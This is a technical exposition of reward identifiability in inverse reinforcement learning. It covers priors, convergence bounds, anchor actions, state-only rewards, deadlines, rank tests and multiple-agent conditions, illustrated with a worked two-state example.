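Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule. Of all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy, the rule selects the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the agent visits. It also gives weights of 0.447 for being in R and 0.497 for heading there, plus a constant.

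All three methods can thus agree on the wrong answer, since the true weights are (1, 0). They agree because each favours small rewards, and the example is simple enough for their different notions of "small" to coincide. An analyst who ran all three to check them against one another would become more confident without learning anything more about the agent.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to returning a single answer because the behaviour usually contains too little information to justify one. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that describes what the analyst believes before seeing any behaviour. They then multiply the prior by the likelihood of the observed actions and rescale the result to get the posterior distribution. They assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, but in the two-state world this gives the same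 log-odds and therefore the same line.

If the analyst has unlimited data and gives each weight an independent normal prior centred on zero, the posterior lies entirely on the line, and its position and spread depend on the prior.

| Prior standard deviation of w₁ | Prior standard deviation of w₂ | Posterior for w₁ | Posterior for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 ± 0.74 | 0.50 ± 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 ± 0.11 | 0.01 ± 0.10 |
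| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.09 |

With the first prior, the analyst assigns a 27% probability to the agent disliking R, and more data will never change that figure. After seeing the same behaviour, the analyst with the second prior is confident of almost the right answer, while the analyst with the third is just as confident that the agent cares about heading for R but hardly at all about being there.

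The likelihood is the same at every point on the line, so by Bayes' rule the data do not change the relative probability of any two points. A prior can summarise real knowledge, for example that people rarely care which button they press but do care where the lift takes them. In that case, the evidence for preferring one point on the line to another comes from knowledge about people rather than from the demonstrations, and the analyst should defend it on that basis.

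Choice rules often amount to unstated priors. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, given the complete policy of an optimal expert, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that several later methods also correspond to priors, including a version of maximum margin planning to a Gaussian prior and maximum entropy learning to a uniform one. A uniform prior favours no reward along the line, so the maximum entropy learner's answer depends on where it starts.

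Ramachandran and Amir summarise the posterior by its mean, because the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. They warn that the posterior often has several peaks, so its highest point may be unrepresentative. Choi and Kim prefer the highest point, because the mean also averages over rewards that do not fit the behaviour. In their five-state chain example, the optimal policy for the mean reward takes a different action from the expert in one state, even though they centred the prior on the true reward. Neither summary can recover a position on the line that the data do not determine.

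Choi and Kim also ran an experiment on a 24 × 24 grid with 36 features, in which they knew the true weights. They measured the distance between the learned and true weights and the value an agent would lose by following the learned reward.

| Method | Error in weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy likelihood with the true prior | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |

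In Choi and Kim's experiment, maximum entropy learning had about seven times the weight error of maximum margin planning but lost far less value. They attribute the poor policy of maximum margin planning to the small amount of training data. Giving the maximum entropy method the distribution from which they had drawn the true weights cut its weight error by 86% with the same demonstrations, but an analyst does not have that distribution outside an experiment.

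### What the convergence theorems bound

Since 2023, several groups have proved how quickly inverse reinforcement learning improves with more data. Their theorems bound different quantities, so an error that goes to zero does not always mean that the learner finds the true reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error in behaviour for linear rewards, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions, which is zero when the two match. In their Theorem 4.4, the part of this error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Earlier guarantees shrank only as 1/√n, so making them ten times tighter took a hundred times as much data, rather than ten times.

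The same theorem bounds the squared error in the weights at a rate of 1/n, but it scales the error in each direction by the curvature of the learner's loss. The theorem assumes some curvature in every direction, whereas the loss in the two-state example is flat along the line. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis can still cover such cases by treating all equivalent weights as a single point. The error between the true weights (1, 0) and the crossing weights (−9, 9) is then zero, although they are 13.5 apart. When transitions are deterministic, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for this scaled error, by Theorem 4.5, even if the learner already knows roughly where the weights are.

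They also prove that the flat directions are the same at every weight vector. Because the curvature does not depend on the demonstrations, an analyst who knows the dynamics and features can compute it before collecting any data, using any convenient guess for the weights, such as all zeros, and find which combinations of weights will stay hidden.

Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in the policy and in one chosen reward. Their learner first estimates the policy from one long recording and then applies the least-squares rule. They prove (Theorem 4.5) that the estimated reward approaches the least-squares reward about as fast as the estimated policy approaches the true one. In the two-state world, the estimated reward therefore converges quickly to (0.447, 0.497). They state that their rule selects one reward from the feasible set and does not remove the ambiguity.

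Their rates also show how hard the policy can be to learn when states are continuous. If the soft-optimal values have smoothness β and a state consists of d numbers, Theorem 4.8 bounds the squared error by roughly N^(−2β/(2β+d)) after N steps. With β = 1 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. Theorem 4.10 gives a lower bound with the same dependence on N. This lower bound holds even when the learner knows the shaping term, so it reflects only the difficulty of learning the policy.

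*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) bounds the error in estimating the whole feasible reward set. It studies perfectly optimal experts. Finding a single feasible reward for such an expert is trivial, because a reward of zero everywhere is always feasible. A formula generates the whole set from every function V of states and every non-negative penalty A for actions the expert never takes, much as in Skalse and Abate's description of optimal agents. The learner estimates the dynamics and the expert's actions, then substitutes these estimates into the formula.

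Zhao and colleagues measure the error by putting the same V and A into the true and estimated formulas, comparing how the two resulting rewards value a policy, and taking the worst case over V and A. Their algorithm makes this error small with a number of recorded episodes that grows polynomially with problem size, provided the recordings cover the states that matter. Metelli and colleagues proved results in 2021 for learners that can query a simulator at any state and action, and Lindner and colleagues extended the theory in 2023 to learners that explore for themselves. Zhao and colleagues object that Lindner's measure of error does not properly account for mistakes in the estimated dynamics, so a learner can have zero error by that measure even when its estimated set is far from the true one.

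A bound on the feasible set makes the ambiguity more explicit than a bound on one chosen reward, but does not reduce it. With more data, the learner's estimate gets closer to the true set, which still contains many rewards. For the soft-optimal agent in the example, even if the learner located the line exactly, it would still have to choose a point on it.

### The case for learning a reward anyway

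In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Arora and Doshi argue against copying behaviour directly without learning a reward. Even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, and there may be no simple way to repair it. The reward still applies, so an agent can plan again with the new dynamics. Abbeel and Ng likewise regard the reward as the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task.

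An experiment by Abbeel and Ng supports the claim about succinctness. They tested learners on a 128 × 128 grid where each cell's reward depended only on which of 64 blocks it was in. Their method needed far fewer demonstrations than a learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere. Two other learners used a single rule for all the cells in a block and never reached the expert's performance, because the best action varies within a block.

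This advantage depends on the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare their bounds with those for behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to demonstrations. When transitions are not random, they find the same rate of d/n for both methods, where d is the number of features sufficient to describe the reward in inverse reinforcement learning and the policy in cloning. They recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning when the reverse is true.

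Portability is harder to achieve because it requires the right point on the line. Suppose the two-state agent can choose where to start. Starting in R is worth w₁ more than starting in L. An agent with the true reward would give up to 1 unit of reward to start in R, one with the heading reward would give up nothing, and one with weights (−1, 1.8) would give up to 1 unit to start in L. Arora and Doshi are right that a copied policy doesn't determine this choice. A learned reward does, but the result depends entirely on the choice rule or the prior. A second discount factor could separate these weights, because the line's slope depends on the discount factor.

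Transport planners face this problem when they want to predict how drivers will respond to a toll or a closed road. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of travel behaviour and warn that a model can match observed routes without recovering travellers' preferences. They accept a learned policy for predicting travel under present conditions, but for claims about preferences they ask for either identified weights or a reward that has stayed stable across specified settings. They find that transport studies have so far produced little evidence about actual interventions or transfer between road networks.

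## When does one agent in one environment reveal its reward?

A soft-optimal agent's policy leaves one number per state of its reward undetermined, so an observer needs an assumption that fixes those numbers to recover a unique reward. Researchers have assumed that they know the reward for one action, that the reward depends only on the state, that it stays constant as a deadline approaches, or that it combines a few known features. Any of these assumptions can make the reward unique, but the recovered reward may be wrong if the assumption is false.

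### A known reward for one action

Magnac and Thesmar made the reward unique by fixing the payoffs of one reference action. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) uses the same assumption with neural networks and calls the action an anchor. The method requires a known action a* and a known function g such that r(s,a*) = g(s). Usually the anchor is the action of doing nothing, and g is zero.

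Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that this is enough. In a soft-optimal policy, the anchor's value Q(s,a*) equals V(s) + λ log π(a*|s). It also equals the anchor's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a*|s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a*) V(s′)

V is the only unknown in this equation. The equation has the same form as the value equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives g(s) − λ log π(a*|s) at each step, so it has exactly one solution. Substituting V and the policy into the formula for the feasible reward set then gives the reward for every other action.

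An observer who assumes that the reward for heading for L is 0 in both states will infer the heading reward. The agent heads for L with probability 0.289, and −log 0.289 = 1.241, so V(L) = 1.241 + 0.9V(L) and V(R) = 1.241 + 0.9V(L). Both values are 12.41. The reward for heading for R is then −0.341 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 12.41 = 0.9 in each state. No other reward fits both the policy and the assumption, but the assumption is false. If the observer had known that the reward for heading for L is 1 in R and 0 in L, the same calculation would have returned the true reward.

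Theorem 2 of *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that knowing any one weighted average of the rewards in each state is enough to identify the reward. An anchor is the special case where one action has all the weight. If the observer instead assumes that the two rewards in each state average to zero, the recovered rewards are 0.45 for heading to R and −0.45 for heading to L.

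In all these cases there is one linear equation and one unknown per state, so a solution exists whatever the agent does, and behaviour cannot show that an anchor is false. Kang therefore calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since the model can still represent any preferences over states and actions. This is correct for fitting behaviour, but the choice of anchor still affects predictions. If the discount factor fell to 0.5, an agent with the heading reward would still head for R with probability 0.711, while the real agent's probability would fall to 0.622.

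Analysts therefore have to justify the anchor from outside the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that they typically choose it from domain knowledge, and traces the zero-reward anchor to Rust's model of engine replacement. Geng and colleagues applied this anchor to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, assuming that staying out of a market earns nothing. The five most rewarding markets they found for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its biggest hub. When they raised the number of non-stop competitors in each market from 5 to 9, the model predicted that most airlines would become less likely to enter but that American would become more likely, which they attributed to factors missing from their data. These results are plausible, but they do not test the zero-reward assumption, which could be wrong if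 an airline that stays out of a market still pays for idle aircraft.

They also ran a simulation in which their method recovered the reward more accurately than three alternatives. The simulated agent received zero reward for the anchor action, so the comparison measures how well the method works when its assumption holds.

An anchor also makes the reward sensitive to mistakes in the estimated policy. In Geng and colleagues' error bound, a mistake of up to ε in the log-probabilities can add as much as 2λε/(1 − γ) to the average error in the reward. With temperature λ = 1 and discount factor γ = 0.9, this is 20ε. The problem is worst when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate.

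### Rewards that depend only on the state

Geng and colleagues warn that their method may fail if the true reward depends only on the state. In that case every action in a state has the same reward, so if one action always has zero reward, every reward must be zero.

Assuming a state-only reward leads to a different way of finding V. If two actions pay the same now, the agent can prefer one of them only because of where it leads. For any actions a and b in state s,

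λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σₛ′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when some function V solves all these equations (Theorem 5). When such a reward exists, it is identifiable up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is a state in which two actions lead to different expected values of that function (Corollary 3).

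In the two-state world, the log-odds of heading for R are 0.9 in both states, so the equation in each state is 0.9 = 0.9[V(R) − V(L)], and the values differ by 1. Because both states offer the same destinations, the rewards also differ by 1, which is the true difference.

Here there are two equations for one unknown, so a policy can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. For example, no state-only reward could explain an agent that headed for R with probability 0.711 from L but 0.807 from R. But a policy can also satisfy both equations when the assumption is false. An agent with the heading reward has the same log-odds in both states, so the observer would wrongly conclude that it receives a reward for being in R.

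The condition in Corollary 3 can fail even when the reward is state-only. Suppose an agent at home can visit either of two shops, and must go home after visiting one. Adding 0.9 to the reward for being at home and subtracting 1 from the reward for being in either shop does not change the agent's choices, because with a discount factor of 0.9, each trip gains 0.9 and then loses 0.9 × 1. An observer can therefore learn which shop the agent prefers, but not whether it prefers shops to home.

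Cao and colleagues describe such cases by linking two states if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states (Corollary 4). The shops are linked to each other, but nothing links them to home. L and R are linked because the agent can go to either from L. Adversarial methods with state-only networks rely on a similar condition.

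When outcomes are random, the reward can remain ambiguous even if all the states are linked. Suppose that in each of three states, A, B and C, one action always leads to B and the other leads to A or C with equal probability. The states are all linked, but the agent cannot favour A over C, so raising the reward in C by 1 and lowering it in A by 1 would not change its behaviour. Corollary 4 excludes this case by requiring each state to have as many independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states.

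The assumption's main limitation is that it rules out effort, fuel, tolls and any other penalty for acting. If the equations have no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for V, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small in a certain sense.

### A constant reward and a deadline

A deadline can reveal the reward without an anchor or the assumption that the reward doesn't depend on actions. Potential shaping adds a term γᵀΦ(s_T) to an agent's total reward. This term vanishes in an endless task, but with a deadline at step T it rewards the agent for finishing in a state with high potential. Rewards that produce the same behaviour in an endless task can therefore produce different behaviour near the deadline.

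Suppose the two-state agent knows when it will stop and receives nothing afterwards. With the true reward, it heads for R with probability 0.711 at every step except the last, when it has no future to plan for and chooses each action with probability 0.5. With the heading reward, the probability stays at 0.711 to the end. With the crossing reward, the agent almost certainly finishes in R, because its last choice earns 9 more if it leads there.

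The deadline helps identify the reward only if the reward stays the same throughout. An agent whose heading reward switched off at the last step would behave exactly like the real agent. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can change with time, the deadline removes none of the usual ambiguity.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) analyse this setting with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. The probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can infer how much more reward one path earns than another. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability also requires finding the reward for each state and action, up to one overall constant.

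Recovering individual rewards from path totals is like working out the prices of goods from shopping receipts. Without discounting, each path's total is the sum of the unknown rewards, each multiplied by the number of times the agent collects it. To solve for the rewards, the observer needs paths with enough different combinations of visits.

Some environments never provide them. Suppose the agent in the two-state world must always move to the other state, by one of two roads. Every path then alternates between L and R. Adding 0.9 to every reward in L and subtracting 1 from every reward in R changes the totals of all paths from a given start by the same amount, so the agent's behavior stays the same. The same problem arises whenever the lengths of all cycles (paths that return to where they began) share a divisor greater than 1.

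A world avoids the problem if it has two cycles of coprime lengths a and b, meaning that a and b share no factor greater than 1. An agent can then fill any number of steps from ab upwards by repeating the two cycles, so it can reach any state at the same late step by routes with different combinations of visits. Kim and colleagues prove that when an agent can get from any state and action to any other, a weakly identifiable reward is strongly identifiable at some horizon exactly when no number greater than 1 divides all the cycle lengths. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, because staying is a cycle of length 1.

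Cao and colleagues extend these results to random outcomes using two conditions. One is full access, which means that the agent might be in any state when it makes its last decision. They prove in Theorem 3 that the reward is identifiable only if the environment has full access at some horizon. With full access, the observer sees the last-step policy in every state. This policy and v(s), the agent's value in each state with one decision left, together determine the reward.

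Full action-rank ensures that the observer can find v. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the discounted expected number of visits to each state. An environment with n states has full action-rank if n of these lists are linearly independent. For any sequence, the agent's value at the start is the sum of the numbers in its list, each multiplied by v for that state, plus a term that the observer can compute from the policy. By Theorem 4, full access and full action-rank together determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the observer knows the reward for the final state and that some constant reward explains the policy. With full access but not full action-rank, the reward is not identifiable.

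In the original two-state world, two steps are enough. An agent that starts in L and stays there has discounted visit counts of (1.9, 0) for L and R, and one that moves to R has (1, 0.9). These vectors are linearly independent, and the agent can make its last decision in either state.

Cao and colleagues also give an example with three states, where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. Its cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and their general formula guarantees that a horizon of 7 is enough. Some paths of that length from A visit A, B and C (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 0) times, and these three vectors are linearly independent. Checking the paths directly shows that a horizon of only 5 is enough without discounting.

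Randomness can make even weak identifiability fail. Kim and colleagues consider a world where the next state is completely random and doesn't depend on the agent's action. Adding 10 to the reward in one state doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't change its chance of reaching that state. Cao and colleagues' Corollary 2 restores the result for random worlds if the agent has enough independent actions in every state, as in the state-only case.

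Kim and colleagues advise that a neuroscientist studying mice should build a maze in which the mouse can stay still, because this guarantees strong identifiability. Their advice depends on the mouse knowing when the session will end and planning for it. A mouse that doesn't expect the end will behave as if the task were endless, and the original two-state world shows that being able to stay still doesn't guarantee strong identifiability in an endless task.

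A deadline also provides little useful data per episode. In the two-state example, only the last decision in each episode distinguishes the true reward from the heading reward, so the observer must watch many separate episodes rather than one long one.

### Known features and a rank test

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whether the weights are unique depends on the features and the environment. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a linear algebra test for uniqueness. The test is for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, but the idea is easiest to see in a task that never ends.

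The observer first builds a matrix B of the reward changes that leave behaviour the same. B has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state. Each state's column shows how every reward changes if v rises by 1 in that state, using the formula v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a)v(s′). For the two-state world, B is the following.

| | v(L) rises by 1 | v(R) rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0.1 | 0 |
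| L to R | 1 | −0.9 |
| R to L | −0.9 | 1 |
| Stay in R | 0 | 0.1 |

A second matrix, F, has columns that span the rewards allowed by the assumption. For a state-only reward, one column is 1 in both rows for L and the other is 1 in both rows for R. The observer then puts B and F side by side and computes the rank of the combined matrix, written [B F]. The number of independent changes that are both allowed and invisible is

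rank(B) + rank(F) − rank([B F])

If the result is 0, the reward is unique. If it is 1, the observer must check whether the remaining change is just a constant. The number of rows minus rank([B F]) is the number of independent conditions a policy must satisfy to fit the assumption. If this number is 0, every policy fits the assumption.

In the two-state world, B has rank 2, and so does F for each assumption below.

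| Assumption | Rank of [B F] | Still undetermined | Conditions on the policy | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the state | 3 | A constant | 1 | 1 more in R than in L |
| Heading for L is worth 0 | 4 | Nothing | 0 | 0.9 for heading to R |
| Staying put is worth 0 | 4 | Nothing | 0 | 9 for L to R, −9 for R to L |
| Features "in R" and "action leads to R" | 3 | A line of weights | 1 | Any weights with 0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9 |
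| Features "in R" and "changes state" | 4 | Nothing | 0 | 1 for being in R, 0 for changing state |

The state-only reward and the features "in R" and "action leads to R" have the same ranks. The remaining freedom in the state-only reward is a harmless constant, but with the two features it affects whether being in R is rewarding. Replacing "action leads to R" with "changes state" makes the weights unique, and here they are correct. But the weights would be the same if the agent actually had the heading reward, and in that case they would be wrong.

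For a task with a deadline, Shehab and colleagues treat the rewards and the values at every step as unknowns. For each step, each state the agent can be in and each action, there is an equation

r(s,a) − V_t(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a)V_{t+1}(s′) = λ log π_t(a|s)

To run the test, an analyst lists the states the agent can reach at each step and builds the matrix of coefficients on the left-hand side of the equations. The analyst then finds all the changes to the unknowns that leave every equation satisfied, and keeps the part of each change that concerns the rewards. Without features, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the only remaining change is adding a constant to every reward, which is always possible. With features, the analyst keeps only the changes that the features can express.

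The coefficients do not depend on the policy, so an analyst can run this test before observing the agent. The test also takes much less computation than checking full action-rank directly. For a grid of 25 cells, 4 actions and a horizon of 15, the matrix has at most 1,500 rows and 475 columns, while the direct check covers about 268 million action sequences. Once the analyst has a policy, they can use the same equations to check whether any constant reward explains it.

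Shehab and colleagues distinguish several degrees of ambiguity. Two rewards are weakly equivalent if, for each starting state, their totals differ by the same amount on every path from that state. They are strongly equivalent if that amount is also the same for every starting state. The changed reward in the two-road world is only weakly equivalent to the original, because over two steps it adds nothing to paths from L but subtracts 0.19 from paths from R. A stricter condition is that the rewards differ by the same constant in every state and action. Testing for weak or strong equivalence can take much longer than testing for this condition, because the number of paths usually grows exponentially with the horizon.

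They tried the test on a 5 × 5 grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. The reward was strongly identifiable with a horizon of 15, but not if the agent could never remain in the same cell, because every cycle then has even length. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each step changes the colour of the agent's cell, so the agent needs an even number of steps to return to the same cell. The reward was also unidentifiable when the agent started in a strip of cells that it could leave but never re-enter.

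In one grid, a wall made the reward unidentifiable. When Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station, it became identifiable in all four placements they tried. These features usually could not express a constant reward, so the observer could often recover their weights exactly, with no unknown constant.

A rank test gives a yes or no answer, but an environment can pass it and still be almost uninformative. Suppose heading for R in the two-state world led there only 51% of the time, and heading for L led to R 49% of the time. A state-only reward would still be identifiable, but the log-odds of heading for R would be only 0.018. Estimating the difference in reward to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 1.2 million decisions, compared with about 600 in the original world. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend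 checking how close the equations are to losing rank, using the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is zero because of the unknown constant.)

### How could anyone know which restriction holds?

In the two-state world, the state-only assumption and the assumption that heading for L is worth 0 would together make every reward zero, so the agent would choose each action with probability 0.5. The observed probability of 0.711 means that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't determine which.

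Kang prefers the anchor because it works with action-dependent rewards, random outcomes and any pattern of connections between states. Every policy is compatible with the anchor, which is why it applies so widely and also why behaviour cannot provide evidence for it. Behaviour can, however, contradict the state-only assumption. In a world with 25 states and 4 actions where that assumption identifies the reward up to a constant, a policy must satisfy 51 independent conditions to fit it, and is unlikely to satisfy them all by chance.

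Even then, the observer cannot distinguish an agent that is rewarded for being in a state from one that is rewarded for reaching it. Replacing any state-only reward f(s) with a reward of γf(s′) for reaching the next state s′ is a case of potential shaping, so both rewards produce the same policy in any endless task and satisfy the same conditions. The heading reward is the true reward changed in this way. Adding states to the environment does not remove this ambiguity.

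Knowing how the agent gets its reward can settle the question. A company's accounts may show what it earns when it stays out of a market, and an experimenter who feeds an animal knows whether the food depends on what the animal does or where it is. We know less when the reward includes effort, boredom or anything else that nobody records.

An experimenter can also impose a deadline that the agent knows about. The two assumptions then predict different probabilities for the last choice, 0.5 under the state-only reward and 0.711 under the heading reward. About forty last choices would usually be enough to tell them apart. This check assumes that the reward stays constant to the end, which may be easier to defend than an assumption about what heading for L is worth. Without a deadline, an observer can look for similar evidence by watching the agent in a second environment.

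## How much do more environments or more agents reveal?

One soft-optimal agent's policy does not show how much of an action's advantage is immediate reward and how much is future value. A lower discount factor shrinks only the future part, so an observer who sees agents with two different discount factors act on the same reward can separate the two parts.

In the two-state world, an agent with weight w₁ on being in R and w₂ on heading there has log-odds of γw₁ + w₂ for heading to R. Suppose a second agent has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. The true reward then gives a probability of 0.622 for heading to R, while the heading reward gives 0.711 and the crossing reward 0.989. An observer who measures 0.622, which is log-odds of 0.5, has two equations:

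0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9

0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.5

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4w₁ = 0.4, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Each agent's behaviour confines the weights to a line, and the two lines cross at the true reward.

Different dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose the second agent also has a discount factor of 0.9, but with probability 2/9 it ends up in the state it was not heading for. Heading for R then raises its chance of getting there by only 7/9 − 2/9 = 5/9. The future part of the advantage shrinks from 0.9w₁ to 0.5w₁, which gives the same second equation.

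### Value-distinguishing pairs

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any reward r(s,a). They consider two soft-optimal agents with the same states, actions and reward, but with discount factors γ and γ̃ and dynamics T and T̃. They call the pair value-distinguishing if, whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

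for every state and action, at least one of the functions is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that the first agent's behaviour cannot reveal, and the right side is one that the second agent's behaviour cannot reveal. The definition therefore requires that the two agents have no hidden changes in common except adding a constant.

By their Theorem 2, the policies of a value-distinguishing pair either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no single reward explains both agents. To prove it, they write the reward with the formula for the feasible reward set, once for each agent, and set the two expressions equal:

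λ log[π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)] = γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ T̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s)

The observer knows the left side, and only the value functions v and ṽ are unknown. The difference between any two solutions satisfies the equation in the definition, so this difference must be constant. Once the observer knows v up to a constant, the formula gives the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues also tested this numerically, with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They first fitted a reward six times, from random starting points, to the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

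### A condition that an analyst can check

It is hard to check the definition directly because it refers to every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent rank test. For each agent, the analyst builds the matrix B of reward changes that leave its behaviour the same, with one column per state, as in the test for a single environment. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

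rank([B₁ B₂]) = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The combined matrix has 2|S| columns, and the rank is always at least one lower because neither agent reveals an added constant. If the rank is lower still, the agents share another hidden change, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The test extends to three or more agents.

For the two-state agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the combined matrix has four columns and rank 3. The two policies therefore determine all four rewards up to a constant, even if the observer does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the two features.

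Rolland and colleagues show that when only the discount factor differs, the condition reduces to the one under which a single agent reveals a state-only reward. A second discount factor removes the need to assume a state-only reward, but the agent must still be able to influence where it goes. In the world with a home and two shops, the agent alternates between home and a shop whatever it does, so no number of discount factors would show whether it prefers shops to home.

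Rolland and colleagues first tested the condition on random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 trials. They then used a grid of 100 cells where a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. The reward included penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left, so it could not be written as a function of state alone. They recovered the reward up to a constant from two agents whose probabilities of a random move were 0.2 and 0.4, and also from two agents that differed only in their discount factors.

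Known features make the condition easier to meet. If F is the matrix of d linearly independent features, the analyst computes the rank of

[B₁ B₂ 0]
[B₁ 0 F]

A matrix of rank 2|S| + d determines the weights exactly. If the features can express a constant reward, the highest possible rank is 2|S| + d − 1, which determines the reward up to a constant. The features "in R" and "action leads to R" cannot express a constant reward, and the matrix for the two-state agents has rank 6, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 is the only solution.

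### Variables the agent cannot influence

Some ambiguity remains however many agents the observer watches. Suppose it rains on some days in the two-state world, and the weather depends only on the previous day's weather. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days doesn't change the agent's choices, because the agent collects the extra reward equally often whatever it does. This is true for any discount factor and any probabilities of rain.

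Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward if the environments contain an exogenous variable, which is one the agents cannot influence. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each agent's environment. Exogenous variables are common in economics, where a small firm cannot influence interest rates or the overall demand for its product.

In one experiment, a randomly changing wind blew across the grid, giving 400 combinations of cell and wind direction. Observing agents that faced different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity about the reward at first, but adding more than four agents did not reduce it further.

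Rolland and colleagues also studied a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest when its productivity varies at random. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the required rank was 799, but observing two firms facing different amounts of randomness gave only 552. This leaves 248 independent changes to the reward that would not alter either firm's behaviour, compared with 400 for a single firm. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. The rank rose to 803, the highest possible, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. These features cannot express a bonus for high productivity alone, so using them rules out the changes that observing a second firm could not.

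Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the question. An observer who does not know whether the two-state agent likes rain can still predict what it will do in any weather, but cannot tell how much it would value living somewhere drier.

### When two agents are too similar

Any two different discount factors pass the rank test in the two-state world, but some pairs reveal much more than others. The observer calculates w₁ by dividing the difference between the agents' log-odds by the difference between their discount factors, so a small difference in discount factors magnifies any error in the log-odds.

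After 1,000 decisions from each agent, the standard errors of the log-odds are 0.070 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.065 for 0.5. The difference between the log-odds has a standard error of 0.096, and dividing by 0.4 gives a standard error of 0.24 for w₁. If the second discount factor is 0.8, the observer divides by 0.1, and the standard error of w₁ is 0.98. With an estimate of 1 ± 0.98, the observer can hardly distinguish the true reward from the heading reward, where w₁ is 0. The table gives the result for several agents paired with the original one.

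| Second discount factor | Second equation | Angle between the lines | Standard error of w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w₂ = 0 | 42° | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.5 | 15° | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0.8 | 3.3° | 0.98 |
| 0.89 | 0.89w₁ + w₂ = 0.89 | 0.3° | 9.9 |

A system of equations is badly conditioned when small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring this with a ratio of singular values, which is 7.5 for the pair 0.9 and 0.5 and 34 for the pair 0.9 and 0.8. An observer of the second pair would need about 17 times as many decisions to match the precision of the first.

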